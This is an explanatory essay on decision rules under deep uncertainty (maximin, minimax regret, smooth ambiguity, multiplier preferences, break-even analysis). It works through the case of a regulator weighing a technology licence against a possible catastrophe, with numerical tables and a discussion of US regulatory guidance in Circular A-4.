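A regulator may be able to license the technology in some regions, or for some users, and not others. If benefit and loss both shrink in proportion, she can grant a share *s* of the licence. Under the 0.001% model she then misses out on 9.99(1 − *s*), and under the 10% model she loses 90*s*. Raising *s* reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

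*s* = 9.99/(9.99 + 90) ≈ 0.10

Under minimax regret, the regulator would therefore grant about a tenth of the licence. Its largest regret would then be about $8.99bn, compared with $9.99bn if it granted nothing. It would still grant nothing under maximin, because any share loses money under the 10% model.

Manski developed this result for medical treatments. A health planner unsure which of two treatments is better can give each to some patients, which limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites a proof that if either treatment might be better, the recommended share of patients receiving each is always strictly between 0 and 1. The same result applies to the licence. Even if catastrophe is certain under one model, the regulator would grant about 1% of the licence.

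*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) defends minimax regret because a decision with small maximum regret is "uniformly near-optimal" across all the possibilities. That is attractive when a small maximum is achievable. In the licence example, the smallest maximum regret the regulator can achieve is $8.99bn, nearly the whole benefit at stake, so the rule can't give her a decision that is near-optimal under both extreme models.

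Splitting a decision is not always possible or fair. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms may require "equal treatment of equals", which would stop a planner from giving similar patients different treatments. If she must choose one treatment for everyone, minimax regret selects the one that would have had the larger share. A regulator who cannot grant a one-tenth licence could draw lots, with a 10% chance of granting the full licence. The expected results would be the same, but the public would face either all of the danger or none of it.

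The more serious difficulty is that a smaller licence may not reduce the risk of catastrophe, since one laboratory could be enough to release a pathogen that spreads worldwide. If a one-tenth licence carries the full risk, it brings a benefit of $1bn and is worth −$99bn under the 10% model, which is $9bn worse than a full licence. The full licence then dominates every partial one, and the regulator must again choose between a full licence and none.

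### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution uses up large resources or means giving up valuable opportunities. Sunstein largely agrees, but argues that the rule has a proper use under Knightian uncertainty. He starts from conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out. Maximin is most plausible when the chooser

- cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes
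- cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees
- would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the bullet is, the second option seems sensible. Gardiner adds that the principle applies only when the threat is realistic.

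One objection is that these conditions make the rule trivial, since recommending paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe requires no theory, and real precautions are expensive. Sunstein therefore proposes a rough cost-benefit test for when to use the rule, based on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. For example, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2bn a year at best and lose $10m at worst. Maximin recommends a ban, but a regulator who can easily absorb a $10m loss has good reason to ignore that advice.

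According to Sunstein, eliminating the worst case causes serious problems when it imposes high risks and costs, forfeits large benefits (including what he calls "miracles"), or creates new risks whose probabilities are also unknown. Suppose the technology in the licence example would remove another hazard, and that the expected loss from leaving that hazard in place is anywhere between zero and $200bn. Refusing is now worth −$200bn at worst and licensing −$90bn, so a regulator who follows maximin grants the licence. Maximin is useful to her only after she has listed the dangers of both actions.

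Applying maximin to many hazards separately can also exhaust a budget, as in Pindyck's example of the twelve catastrophes. Sunstein adds that eliminating even one catastrophe of unknown probability might leave no money for other serious hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Anderson and Zachary illustrate this with the utility function 1 − exp(−*kz*), where *z* is the payoff. As *k* grows, the worst scenario comes to dominate expected utility, however small its probability. Sunstein replies that under Knightian uncertainty there are no probabilities for maximin to ignore. He concedes that the objection can succeed if the uncertainty is bounded, for instance if the chance of catastrophe is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%. Wald's version of maximin would then lead the regulator to refuse a licence that every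 estimate supports. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version would not, because the licence would be worth at least $9.5bn under every admitted probability.

In the original licence example, refusing costs at most $10bn, while a catastrophe would leave a net loss of $990bn. Sunstein's test seems to favour refusal if society can manage without the $10bn. The test is much less definite when the forgone benefit is also enormous, as he thinks it would be if regulators removed every worst case associated with AI. He doesn't say how large a benefit has to be before maximin becomes unreasonable, and he accepts that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases.

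### One model can decide the verdict

The verdicts of these rules depend on very few models. If the regulator removes the 10% model, minimax regret recommends licensing, α-maxmin does so for any α below 1, and maximin leaves her indifferent because the worst remaining result is zero. If she instead adds a model with a probability of 50%, licensing is worth −$490bn at worst. The share she should grant and the value of α at which she starts to refuse both fall from 10% to 2%.

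Further evidence of safety may have no effect under these rules. Suppose 95 new models all gave a probability of 0.001%. The equal-weight average of the 100 estimates would be only 0.11%, and plain expected-value analysis would favour the licence, with an expected value of about +$8.9bn. But the best and worst results would not change, so all three rules would give the same recommendations as before. Farber mentions a variant of α-maxmin that adds a term for the better-understood middle of the distribution, but it requires probabilities for that part.

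In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) studied minimax regret, also known as least worst regret, which planners in Great Britain were using to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. Zachary proved that two scenarios always determine the answer when the decision is about a single quantity with convex costs (costs that curve upwards or are straight lines). The other scenarios make no difference unless one of them becomes more extreme. The one-tenth licence is an example, because it depends only on the 0.001% and 10% models. Anderson and Zachary extended the result to choices of *n* quantities at once, where at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer.

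For ordinary planning, this mainly means that planners should check their extreme scenarios carefully. It is more worrying for catastrophes, because the extreme estimates have the least evidence behind them. A linear pool would at least treat an extreme figure as only one estimate among many.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret has another weakness, which maximin and α-maxmin do not share. Suppose someone proposes an unrestricted release of the technology, with a benefit of $96bn and a possible catastrophe costing $10,000bn. The table shows net benefits under the two extreme models, but the largest regrets are calculated across all five.

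| Action | Net benefit, 0.001% model ($bn) | Net benefit, 10% model ($bn) | Largest regret with two options ($bn) | Largest regret with three options ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | **9.99** | 95.9 |
| License | +9.99 | −90 | 90 | **90** |
| Unrestricted release | +95.9 | −904 | not available | 904 |

When the only options are to refuse or grant the licence, the regulator refuses. If unrestricted release is added as a third option, she grants the licence, even though she doesn't choose the new option. She changes her decision because refusal would now mean giving up $95.9bn under the optimistic models, instead of $9.99bn.

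Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best under at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. An applicant for the licence could submit a reckless second proposal to get the first one approved, and a program that generates its own list of options could produce the same effect by accident. By contrast, *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing actions never changes how maximin expected utility ranks the others.

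The problem can also arise without manipulation. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can carry out any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. Minimax regret selects only Y. If Z is unavailable, it selects both X and Y, even though it did not select Z when Z was available. National Grid has used minimax regret to decide each year which reinforcements to the British electricity network to start.

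Supporters of minimax regret have a partial answer. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option that is never strictly the best under any model cannot change the ranking of the others, so nobody can manipulate the rule with a plainly inferior decoy. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a weaker version of this condition as one of its axioms. A supporter could add that if the unrestricted release is a serious proposal, refusing it might waste $95.9bn, and the regulator should care about that. This is reasonable for genuine options, but it doesn't help her recognise an option that somebody invented to influence her.

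Planners could make manipulation harder by measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one. However, Anderson and Zachary also prove that, with at least three options, a continuous rule based on ordinary regret satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it amounts to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. A regulator therefore cannot keep regret, avoid probabilities and ignore rejected options all at once.

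A related problem is that maximin and minimax regret can recommend different choices depending on whether projects are evaluated separately or together, which matters for software that evaluates one project at a time. Suppose that in scenario A a project costs 3 and leaving it undone costs nothing, while in scenario B the project costs nothing and leaving it undone costs 4. Both rules recommend the project, because its worst cost is 3 instead of 4. Now suppose there are two identical projects. Doing both costs 6 in scenario A, doing neither costs 8 in scenario B, and doing exactly one costs at most 4 in either scenario. Both rules therefore recommend only one project when the two are evaluated together, although they recommend each project when it is evaluated separately. Expected value avoids this problem when costs add up, because the expected cost of two projects is the sum of their expected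 costs.

### Choosing scenarios instead of probabilities

Public bodies often value minimax rules because nobody has to defend a set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary argue that in many cases planners merely replace arbitrary probabilities with "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios". A regulator deciding whether the 10% model is too far-fetched to include is still judging whether it is probable enough to decide the case. Sunstein sees the same problem in Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, since dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires knowing something about its probability.

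Refusing a license is worth zero under every model, so α-maxmin leads to the same decision as expected-value analysis with weights of α on the 10% model and 1 − α on the 0.001% model. Minimax regret leads to the same decision as weighting those two models equally, which implies a catastrophe probability of about 5%. In a choice between licensing and refusing, both rules therefore weight the models implicitly, and the regulator could have reached either decision by choosing the same weights openly.

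Some minimax decisions, however, can't be reproduced by assigning probabilities to the scenarios and minimising the average cost. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, one option costs 4 in the first of three scenarios and 3 in each of the others. Two alternatives cost less in some scenarios but cost 5 in their worst ones, so the minimax rule selects the first option. Yet no set of probabilities would make that option the cheapest on average. Someone who thinks rational choice means maximising expected value would consider this a mistake, but a planner who mainly wants to avoid the worst result may regard it as a sensible compromise.

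Sunstein also rejects the argument that a choice reveals the chooser's real probabilities. A regulator who refuses the licence may seem to think catastrophe has more than a 1% chance, but her refusal doesn't show that she had evidence for that figure. He points out that one could infer probabilities in the same way from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers. This is a defence of the idea that real uncertainty exists, and it doesn't help the regulator decide which models to admit.

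Manski accepts that the list of possibilities is subjective but denies that it has to be arbitrary, because research can derive it from data and credible assumptions. Suppose separate data on three doctors show that their patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70% for the first, 20% and 60% for the second, and 50% and 100% for the third. If researchers can credibly assume that all three groups have the same survival rate, that rate must lie between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. A planner can then apply minimax regret to that range without knowing where in it the true rate lies.

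This works well in medicine, where there are patients to count. For a catastrophe with no past cases, data alone may not exclude any probability between 0% and 100%. If the regulator considers them all, licensing could be worth anything from +$10bn to −$990bn, and under minimax regret the regulator would grant 1% of a divisible licence and refuse an indivisible one. Any narrower range of probabilities depends on theories about how the catastrophe could happen, and the experts disagree about those theories.

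Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners agree on a few core scenarios and attach more extreme ones to them, each no more likely than its core scenario. The planners then find each action's worst expected result under any probabilities that meet this condition, and choose the action for which that result is best. If the regulator treats the 10% model as an extreme version of the 1% model, the 10% model can have at most half the weight, and the worst expected net benefit of licensing rises from −$90bn to −$45bn. She still refuses, but the only judgment about probability she has had to make is that the 10% model is no more likely to be right than the 1% model.

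## Decision rules that weight the models and penalise disagreement

Under maximin, α-maxmin and minimax regret, one or two extreme models can determine whether the regulator grants the licence. A linear pool uses every model but takes no account of disagreement, so five models that all put the probability of catastrophe at 2.22% lead to the same recommendation as the five in the licence example, whose average is 2.22%. Economists have developed several rules that weight each model, as a pool does, but also penalise an action if its expected result varies a lot between models.

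Suppose the regulator gives the 10% model a weight of 5% and each of the other four a weight of 23.75%. The pooled probability is then 0.76%, below the 1% break-even probability. The licence has an expected net benefit of $2.4bn, so it passes under plain expected-value analysis.

### The smooth ambiguity model

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The regulator first calculates the expected utility of an action under each model. She then puts each result through an increasing function φ, and averages the answers with the model weights:

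score of *a* = *w*₁φ(*U*₁) + *w*₂φ(*U*₂) + … + *w*ₙφ(*U*ₙ)

where *U*ᵢ is the expected utility of action *a* under model *i*. If φ is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as it rises, a bad result under one model lowers the score by more than an equally large good result under another raises it.

For the licence, let utility equal money in billions of dollars, and let φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*). The number θ measures how strongly the regulator dislikes disagreement between the models. With this function, adding the same sum to every result never changes her choice. The table shows the calculation for θ = 0.01.

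| Model's probability of catastrophe | Weight | Net benefit of licensing, *x* ($bn) | exp(−0.01*x*) | Weight × exp(−0.01*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 23.75% | +9.99 | 0.905 | 0.215 |
| 0.01% | 23.75% | +9.9 | 0.906 | 0.215 |
| 0.1% | 23.75% | +9 | 0.914 | 0.217 |
| 1% | 23.75% | 0 | 1 | 0.238 |
| 10% | 5% | −90 | 2.460 | 0.123 |

The last column adds up to 1.008, so licensing scores −1.008. Refusing is worth zero under every model and scores −1, which is higher, so the regulator refuses. She can convert a score back into money by finding the certain sum that would earn the same score. For licensing, that sum is −ln(*S*)/θ, where *S* is the total of the last column, or about −$0.75bn.

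| θ (per $bn) | Value of licensing ($bn) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.4 | license |
| 0.004 | +1.3 | license |
| 0.008 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.02 | −6.0 | refuse |
| 0.1 | −60 | refuse |

The verdict reverses when θ reaches about 0.008. As θ grows, the value of licensing approaches −$90bn, the figure the regulator would use under maximin. Unlike maximin, a moderate θ means that evidence about any of the models can affect the result. For example, if new evidence led the regulator to cut the weight on the 10% model from 5% to 1%, she would refuse only if θ were above about 0.034.

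### Aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity

The smooth model represents aversion to risk, a dislike of gambles with known odds, by the shape of the utility function, and aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of not knowing which odds are right, by the shape of φ. If all five models gave a probability of 0.76%, licensing would be worth +$2.4bn at every value of θ. When the models disagree and only their average is 0.76%, licensing is worth −$0.75bn at θ = 0.01. People who accept the smooth model think the regulator may reasonably treat these cases differently, and its critics think she should not.

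Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions about what a person prefers:

- She maximises expected utility when the odds are known.
- She also maximises expected utility, perhaps with a different utility function, when she bets on which model is right.
- She treats any action as a bet of this second kind, which pays whatever the action would be worth to her if a given model were known to be true.

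An ambiguity-averse person is then more cautious about bets on models than about bets with known odds. She might put the chance that a particular expert is the best informed at 20%, but trust that figure much less than a 20% chance in a lottery. If she is equally cautious about both kinds of bet, φ is a straight line and the rule reduces to expected utility with pooled probabilities.

Maximin expected utility does not separate how much a regulator knows from how cautious she is. If one regulator uses a wider set of probabilities than another, she may know less, or she may know the same amount and be more cautious.

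The second assumption is awkward in practice because a bet on which model is right can be settled only if someone eventually finds out. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the smooth rule from preferences over ordinary actions. They give special attention to decision-makers who believe that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for rainfall or share prices but much less so for a single licence, because all five models are compatible with either a catastrophe or none.

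### A search for damaging weights

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached a similar formula from a different question, which was how a central bank should set interest rates when it suspects that its model of the economy is slightly wrong. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) explains that Hansen and Sargent consider a vast number of alternatives to one approximating model, limit how far the alternatives may differ from it, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

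In another version, called *multiplier preferences*, a penalty replaces the limit. Applied to the licence, the regulator searches for the model weights *q* that make an action look worst, but adds a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from her own weights *w*. With *x*ᵢ as the action's net benefit under model *i*, its value is

min over *q* of [ Σ *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1/θ) Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ) ]

The second sum is the *relative entropy* of *q* with respect to *w*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same. By calculus, the most damaging weights are proportional to *w*ᵢexp(−θ*x*ᵢ). Substituting them into the formula gives −ln(Σ *w*ᵢexp(−θ*x*ᵢ))/θ, the same value as the smooth model with an exponential φ.

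At θ = 0.008, where the verdict reverses, the search raises the weight on the 10% model from 5% to about 10%. The weights on the three most optimistic models fall to about 22% each, and the 1% model keeps its 23.75%. Under these weights licensing is worth −$2.9bn, and the penalty adds back $2.9bn, leaving zero. The regulator can therefore interpret refusing at this θ as taking seriously the possibility that she has given the most pessimistic model only half the weight it deserves.

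A program's designer has to specify what the search may alter. Hansen and Sargent alter the probabilities of outcomes within one model, whereas the calculation above alters the weights on five models. If the regulator instead started from the pooled 0.76% and searched directly for a damaging probability of catastrophe, the same θ of 0.008 would raise that probability to about 96%. The results differ because the worst outcome is a loss of $990bn, while the worst expected result under any model is a loss of only $90bn.

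In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini described a wider family, *variational preferences*, in which the penalty can take many forms besides relative entropy. Maximin expected utility belongs to this family. It applies no penalty to probability distributions inside the chosen set and an infinite penalty to those outside it.

### When the weights themselves are uncertain

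A regulator may doubt that she can give the 10% model a weight as exact as 5%. The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed a range of probabilities whose width depends on the stakes. The decision-maker ranks sets of probabilities by how confident she is that each contains the truth. She uses a narrow set in which she has moderate confidence for a minor decision, and a wider set in which she has more confidence for a major one. She can then apply maximin expected utility to the chosen set.

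For example, the regulator might be fairly confident that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 0.5%, but highly confident only that it is between 0.001% and 10%. She uses the wide range for the full licence. At worst, the licence is worth −$90bn, so she refuses it. She uses the narrow range for a pilot project with a hundredth of the licence's benefit and possible loss. At worst, the pilot is worth +$50m, so she approves it. If she used the wide range for both, she would refuse the pilot too.

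Demanding more confidence when more is at stake seems sensible, but someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. An applicant could also split a large project into a hundred pilots, each of which would need less confidence, and have them approved one at a time. The exponential version of the smooth model has the same weakness, because it becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. At θ = 0.004 the licence passes, but a licence with ten times the benefit and ten times the possible loss would fail.

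Dominitz and Manski instead give each possible state of the world a *degree of membership* between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). In the licence example, each model counts as a state. The degrees need not add up to one, so the regulator can raise one model's degree without lowering the others.

They tested three decision rules with these numbers. The first multiplies each state's result by its degree of membership and adds up the products. This is nearly always the same as ordinary expected value, because dividing the degrees by their total turns them into probabilities. The second multiplies each regret by the degree of membership before taking the largest. If the four lower models have full membership and the 10% model has membership *m*, the largest weighted regret is 90*m* from licensing and 9.99 from refusing, in billions of dollars, so the regulator refuses once *m* exceeds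 0.11. The third, a weighted form of maximin, works badly. If every result is positive, a state with zero membership gives every action a worst case of zero, so an impossible state makes all the actions look equal.

The more unusual part of the proposal is a *residual state*, which stands for everything nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski mention Timothy Cogley and Sargent's study of US inflation policy from 1960 onward, in which the central bank averages three economic models. Researchers had not yet developed two of them in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent had to give each a starting weight of 1%. Dominitz and Manski say it would have been more appropriate to treat those two models as part of a residual state.

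Nobody knows what an action would lead to in the residual state, but the decision-maker may be able to set limits on it. Suppose the 10% model has a membership of 0.1, so the regulator would license under weighted regret if there were no residual state. She now adds a residual state in which licensing could be anywhere from $10bn better than refusing to $990bn worse. The weighted regret from licensing becomes $990bn times the residual state's membership, and she refuses if that membership is above about 0.01. Under the weighted sum, licensing remains better up to a membership of about 0.02, above which the rule cannot rank the two actions.

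Dominitz and Manski suggest that this could make sense of the precautionary principle, which favours options with few unknown consequences when most surprises are likely to be unpleasant. In the licence example, however, the whole decision now depends on whether the residual state's membership is 0.005 or 0.02. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to put a number on this membership, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful. If the regulator uses weighted regret as they propose, she also would not update the degrees of membership when data arrive, because she has to choose her whole procedure beforehand.

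### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

Aversion to ambiguity can lead a regulator to abandon her own plans. At θ = 0.01 she refuses the licence, which is worth −$0.75bn to her. Suppose someone then suggests tossing a coin and granting the licence only if it lands heads. This plan halves the expected net benefit of licensing under every model, which reduces the mark-down for disagreement from $3.1bn to $0.7bn. The plan is therefore worth +$0.5bn, and she accepts it. If the coin lands heads, she no longer wants to grant the licence, because the toss is no evidence about the technology. The weights stay the same and licensing is again worth −$0.75bn. If she had foreseen this, she would have preferred a machine that tossed the coin out of her sight and automatically issued the licence on heads.

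Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that consequences like these show ambiguity aversion is not rational. Their examples use an urn like the earlier one, with 30 red balls and 60 yellow or black ones. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". As in the experiment with two urns, no single set of probabilities can justify both preferences.

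In one example, a player who judges bets by their worst case chooses to win $10 if the ball is yellow or black. Someone draws a ball, tells her it is not black, and lets her switch from yellow to red. The chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of yellow could be zero, so she switches. This leaves her with the bet on "red or black" that she turned down at the start. If she paid a small fee to play, and could have had "red or black" for nothing, she is worse off whatever the colour of the ball. A player who foresaw the switch would pay not to learn whether the ball was black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at free data in this way should be embarrassed.

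Some theorists avoid these reversals by requiring people to stick to their original plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that past costs then affect choices for no good reason. Suppose the player can pay $3 at the start to receive $10 if the ball is black. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on yellow when the ball turns out not to be black. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on red. Either way, she faces the same two bets with the same information, and the only difference is money she has already spent.

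In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that nobody should end up with an option that is worse in every case, but does not find the other behaviour irrational. He says a theory can have any two of three features: allowing every kind of attitude to ambiguity, ignoring events that are no longer possible, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. On his account, the player who avoids free information still values it, but sometimes values being unable to change her mind more. By the same reasoning, the regulator could sensibly bind herself to the result of the coin toss, provided she really can.

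Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a simpler explanation of the urn choices. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have set the odds in their own favour, so suspicion is usually wise. People apply this habit to experiments in which nobody can rig the urn. If this explanation is right, the regulator has a good reason to be suspicious of safety estimates from a company that wants a licence, but no similar reason to penalise an honest disagreement between independent scientists.

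Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that treating ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste does not explain why it would be rational. He argues that people should look for choices they can defend under all reasonable probabilities. In his example, a man is deciding whether to follow one of many rival religions, and the evidence for each is equally unclear. With Nehring's payoffs, a religion is worth following only if the chance that it is true is above 5%. If there are more than twenty, they can't all exceed 5%, and the man has no reason to favour one, so he should follow none. If only one were available, he might reasonably follow it. Nehring accepts that this makes choices depend on which options are available, as minimax regret does.

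The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein also acknowledge, in *Rejoinder* (2009), that standard probability theory does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The regulator faces this problem when she has to give the 10% model a weight.

### Choosing θ

The regulator cannot learn what θ should be by studying the technology, because θ describes her attitude and not the evidence. She could try to find it by answering hypothetical questions. Suppose two equally credible models disagree about a project, with one giving an expected gain of $100bn and the other an expected loss. At θ = 0.004, she would accept the project if the loss were below about $71bn. At θ = 0.008, her limit would be about $55bn. The licence decision depends on where her limit lies in this range, and few people could state their limit so precisely.

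Urn experiments are not much help either. Suppose a person thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all yellow or all black. A $10 bet on yellow is then worth $3.33 on average. If she values it at 50 cents less, her θ is about 0.09 per dollar, or 90 million per billion dollars. This is about ten billion times 0.008 per billion dollars, the value at which the licence verdict reverses, so a regulator with her θ would in effect be following maximin. Someone with a θ of 0.008 per billion dollars would show no detectable aversion to ambiguity in a $10 bet. A different φ might fit both kinds of decision, but the regulator would then have to defend the shape of φ as well as its strength.

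The value of θ also depends on the unit of money. If a program's designer sets θ to 0.004 for amounts in billions and a user enters the amounts in millions, the program will apply 1,000 times the intended aversion and refuse the licence it should have approved.

### Getting the same caution from risk aversion

Someone who rejects ambiguity aversion entirely can still justify refusing the licence, for example by reconsidering the weights. If the regulator believes the 10% model deserves a weight of 7.5% instead of 5%, expected value alone justifies refusal.

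She could also be averse to risk. Suppose she applies the exponential function directly to the two possible outcomes, a gain of $10bn and a net loss of $990bn, using the pooled probability of 0.76%. She then refuses once the coefficient of risk aversion exceeds about 0.0005, roughly a fifteenth of the θ needed under the smooth model. At that level, she would pay $10bn to remove a risk with an expected loss of $7.6bn, which is not extreme caution. She also avoids the problem with the coin toss, because an expected-utility maximiser who refuses the licence refuses the coin-toss plan too.

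*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews versions of Nordhaus's DICE model that add random shocks and calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more unit of emissions. When the shock is an irreversible change in the climate, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, greater risk aversion always raises the social cost of carbon in the benchmark examples. When the shocks are to economic growth, greater risk aversion can raise or lower it, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption between years.

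Like maximin, a concave φ, which represents aversion to ambiguity, can favour granting the licence if the technology would also remove another hazard whose expected cost is even more disputed.

Risk aversion gives the regulator no reason to distinguish between five models that agree on 0.76% and five that only average 0.76%. Many people want to make that distinction. Adjusting the weights to produce the desired caution is a poor substitute for penalising disagreement, because a reader who saw a weight of 7.5% in the regulator's report would take it for a judgment about the evidence. A report that gave a weight of 5% and a θ of 0.01 would show that plain expected value favours the licence and that the regulator refused it because of its attitude to disagreement.

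## Finding the probability at which the recommendation changes

Whether the regulator in the licence example grants the licence depends on which rule she uses. She could avoid a lot of argument by finding out beforehand whether her choice of rule matters. She can check this with a simple test when the choice is between a safe option and an option with one uncertain catastrophe.

The test covers every rule that *respects unanimity*, meaning that the rule recommends licensing or refusing whenever that option is better under every model. Suppose the five models stay fixed while the benefit of the licence rises from zero. Below $0.01bn, refusing is better even under the most optimistic model. Above $100bn, licensing is better even under the 10% model. Such a rule must switch from refusing to licensing somewhere between these amounts. It should switch only once, since it would be strange to grant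 the licence for a benefit of $30bn and refuse it for $40bn.

Dividing the benefit at which the recommendation changes by the $1,000bn loss gives the rule's *implied probability*, the single probability with which plain expected-value analysis would give the same recommendation. It must lie between the lowest and highest estimates in the model set.

| Rule | Implied probability | Benefit at which the verdict switches ($bn) | Verdict at $10bn |
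|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1 | license |
| *Break-even probability of the licence* | *1%* | *10* | |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 22 | refuse |
| Minimax regret | 5.0% | 50 | refuse |
| Maximin | 10% | 100 | refuse |

The figure for minimax regret is the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. For α-maxmin it is α × 10% + (1 − α) × 0.001%, so the regulator can get any figure in that range by choosing α.

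Every rule that respects unanimity gives the same verdict if the break-even probability is outside the range of the estimates, but at least two of these rules disagree if it is inside. Maximin leads to refusal whenever the break-even probability is below the highest estimate. *Maximax*, which selects the option with the best possible result, leads to a licence whenever the break-even probability is above the lowest estimate. The regulator can therefore find out whether she has to defend a decision rule by comparing the break-even probability with the lowest and highest estimates.

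Under the smooth ambiguity model, the implied probability depends on the size of the stakes. With a 5% weight on the 10% model and θ at 0.004, the implied probability is 0.87% for the licence and 3.3% for a licence with ten times the benefit and ten times the loss.

The test doesn't cover some methods. Wald's version of maximin has an implied probability of 100%, because it ignores the estimates. A risk-averse regulator may refuse a licence that has a positive expected net benefit under every model. If two teams have separate evidence, the right probability can also be higher than either team's estimate. All the rules can agree and still be wrong, since five models that share a mistake could all be on the wrong side of the break-even point.

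### Catastrophes on both sides

Refusing usually carries some danger too. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a study of how US agencies should treat extreme risks, gives several examples. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or might cause escalation.

When both options carry a risk of the same catastrophe, only the difference between the two probabilities counts, as in the earlier case of a 9.9% background risk. If model *i* gives a probability of *p*ᵢ with the licence and *q*ᵢ without it, licensing is better under that model when

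*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ < benefit/loss

The right-hand side is still 1%. The regulator has to do the subtraction separately for each model, as the following invented figures show.

| Model | Probability if licensed | Probability if refused | Difference | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 points | license |
| B | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | license |
| C | 5% | 1% | 4 points | refuse |

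With only models A and B, every rule that respects unanimity would favour the licence, although the estimates of the total risk run from 0% to 10%. A program that stored the two columns as separate ranges would lose this agreement between the models. It might subtract the lowest probability without the licence (0%) from the highest probability with it (10%) and report that licensing could add ten percentage points of risk, a figure no model supports.

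Model C puts the break-even point inside the range of differences, so the rules can disagree again. Under maximin, the regulator now grants the licence, because the worst result is −$90bn if she grants it and −$99bn if she refuses. Both figures come from model B, in which the world is very dangerous whatever she does. Under minimax regret, she refuses, because the largest regret is $30bn if she grants the licence and $9bn if she refuses.

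### Break-even analysis in government

Agencies often calculate a break-even point when they cannot estimate a probability. Suppose a security rule costs $200m a year, and the attack it is meant to prevent would cost $10bn. The rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every 50 years, which means lowering the annual probability of an attack by two percentage points. If nobody thinks the annual probability is above 1%, the rule cannot lower it by that much and fails the test. If experts think the rule would lower the probability by somewhere between 0.1 and 20 points, the agency knows the reduction it needs, but nobody can say whether the rule would achieve it.

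The licence example has the same difficulty, because the break-even probability is 1% and some models give estimates above it while others give estimates below. Break-even analysis still narrows the debate, because the experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above 1%, not its exact value.

Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, has recommended break-even analysis since 2003 for important costs and benefits that agencies cannot quantify. According to a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), the 2003 version also introduced formal probability analysis for rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars. When a few scientific studies give widely different results, the circular suggests that the agency present several plausible scenarios, along with any information about which is most credible. It doesn't give the agency a rule for choosing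 an action when the best action differs between scenarios.

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. At the end of that month, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 text, which is now in force. E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* quotes Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, calling this "the right thing to do". Joseph Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports updating the guidance, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

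The change affects how catastrophes are valued largely through the discount rate. The 2023 revision set a default rate of 2% a year, while the 2003 circular calls for results at both 3% and 7%. Suppose the licence brings $10bn now and risks a catastrophe in fifty years that would cost $2,700bn at that time. The break-even probability is about 1% at a discount rate of 2%, 1.6% at 3% and 10.9% at 7%. The 10.9% figure is above all five models' estimates, so at a 7% rate the licence passes under every rule that respects unanimity. The 2003 circular also permits an additional calculation at a lower rate when a policy affects future generations, which could reverse the recommendation in this case.

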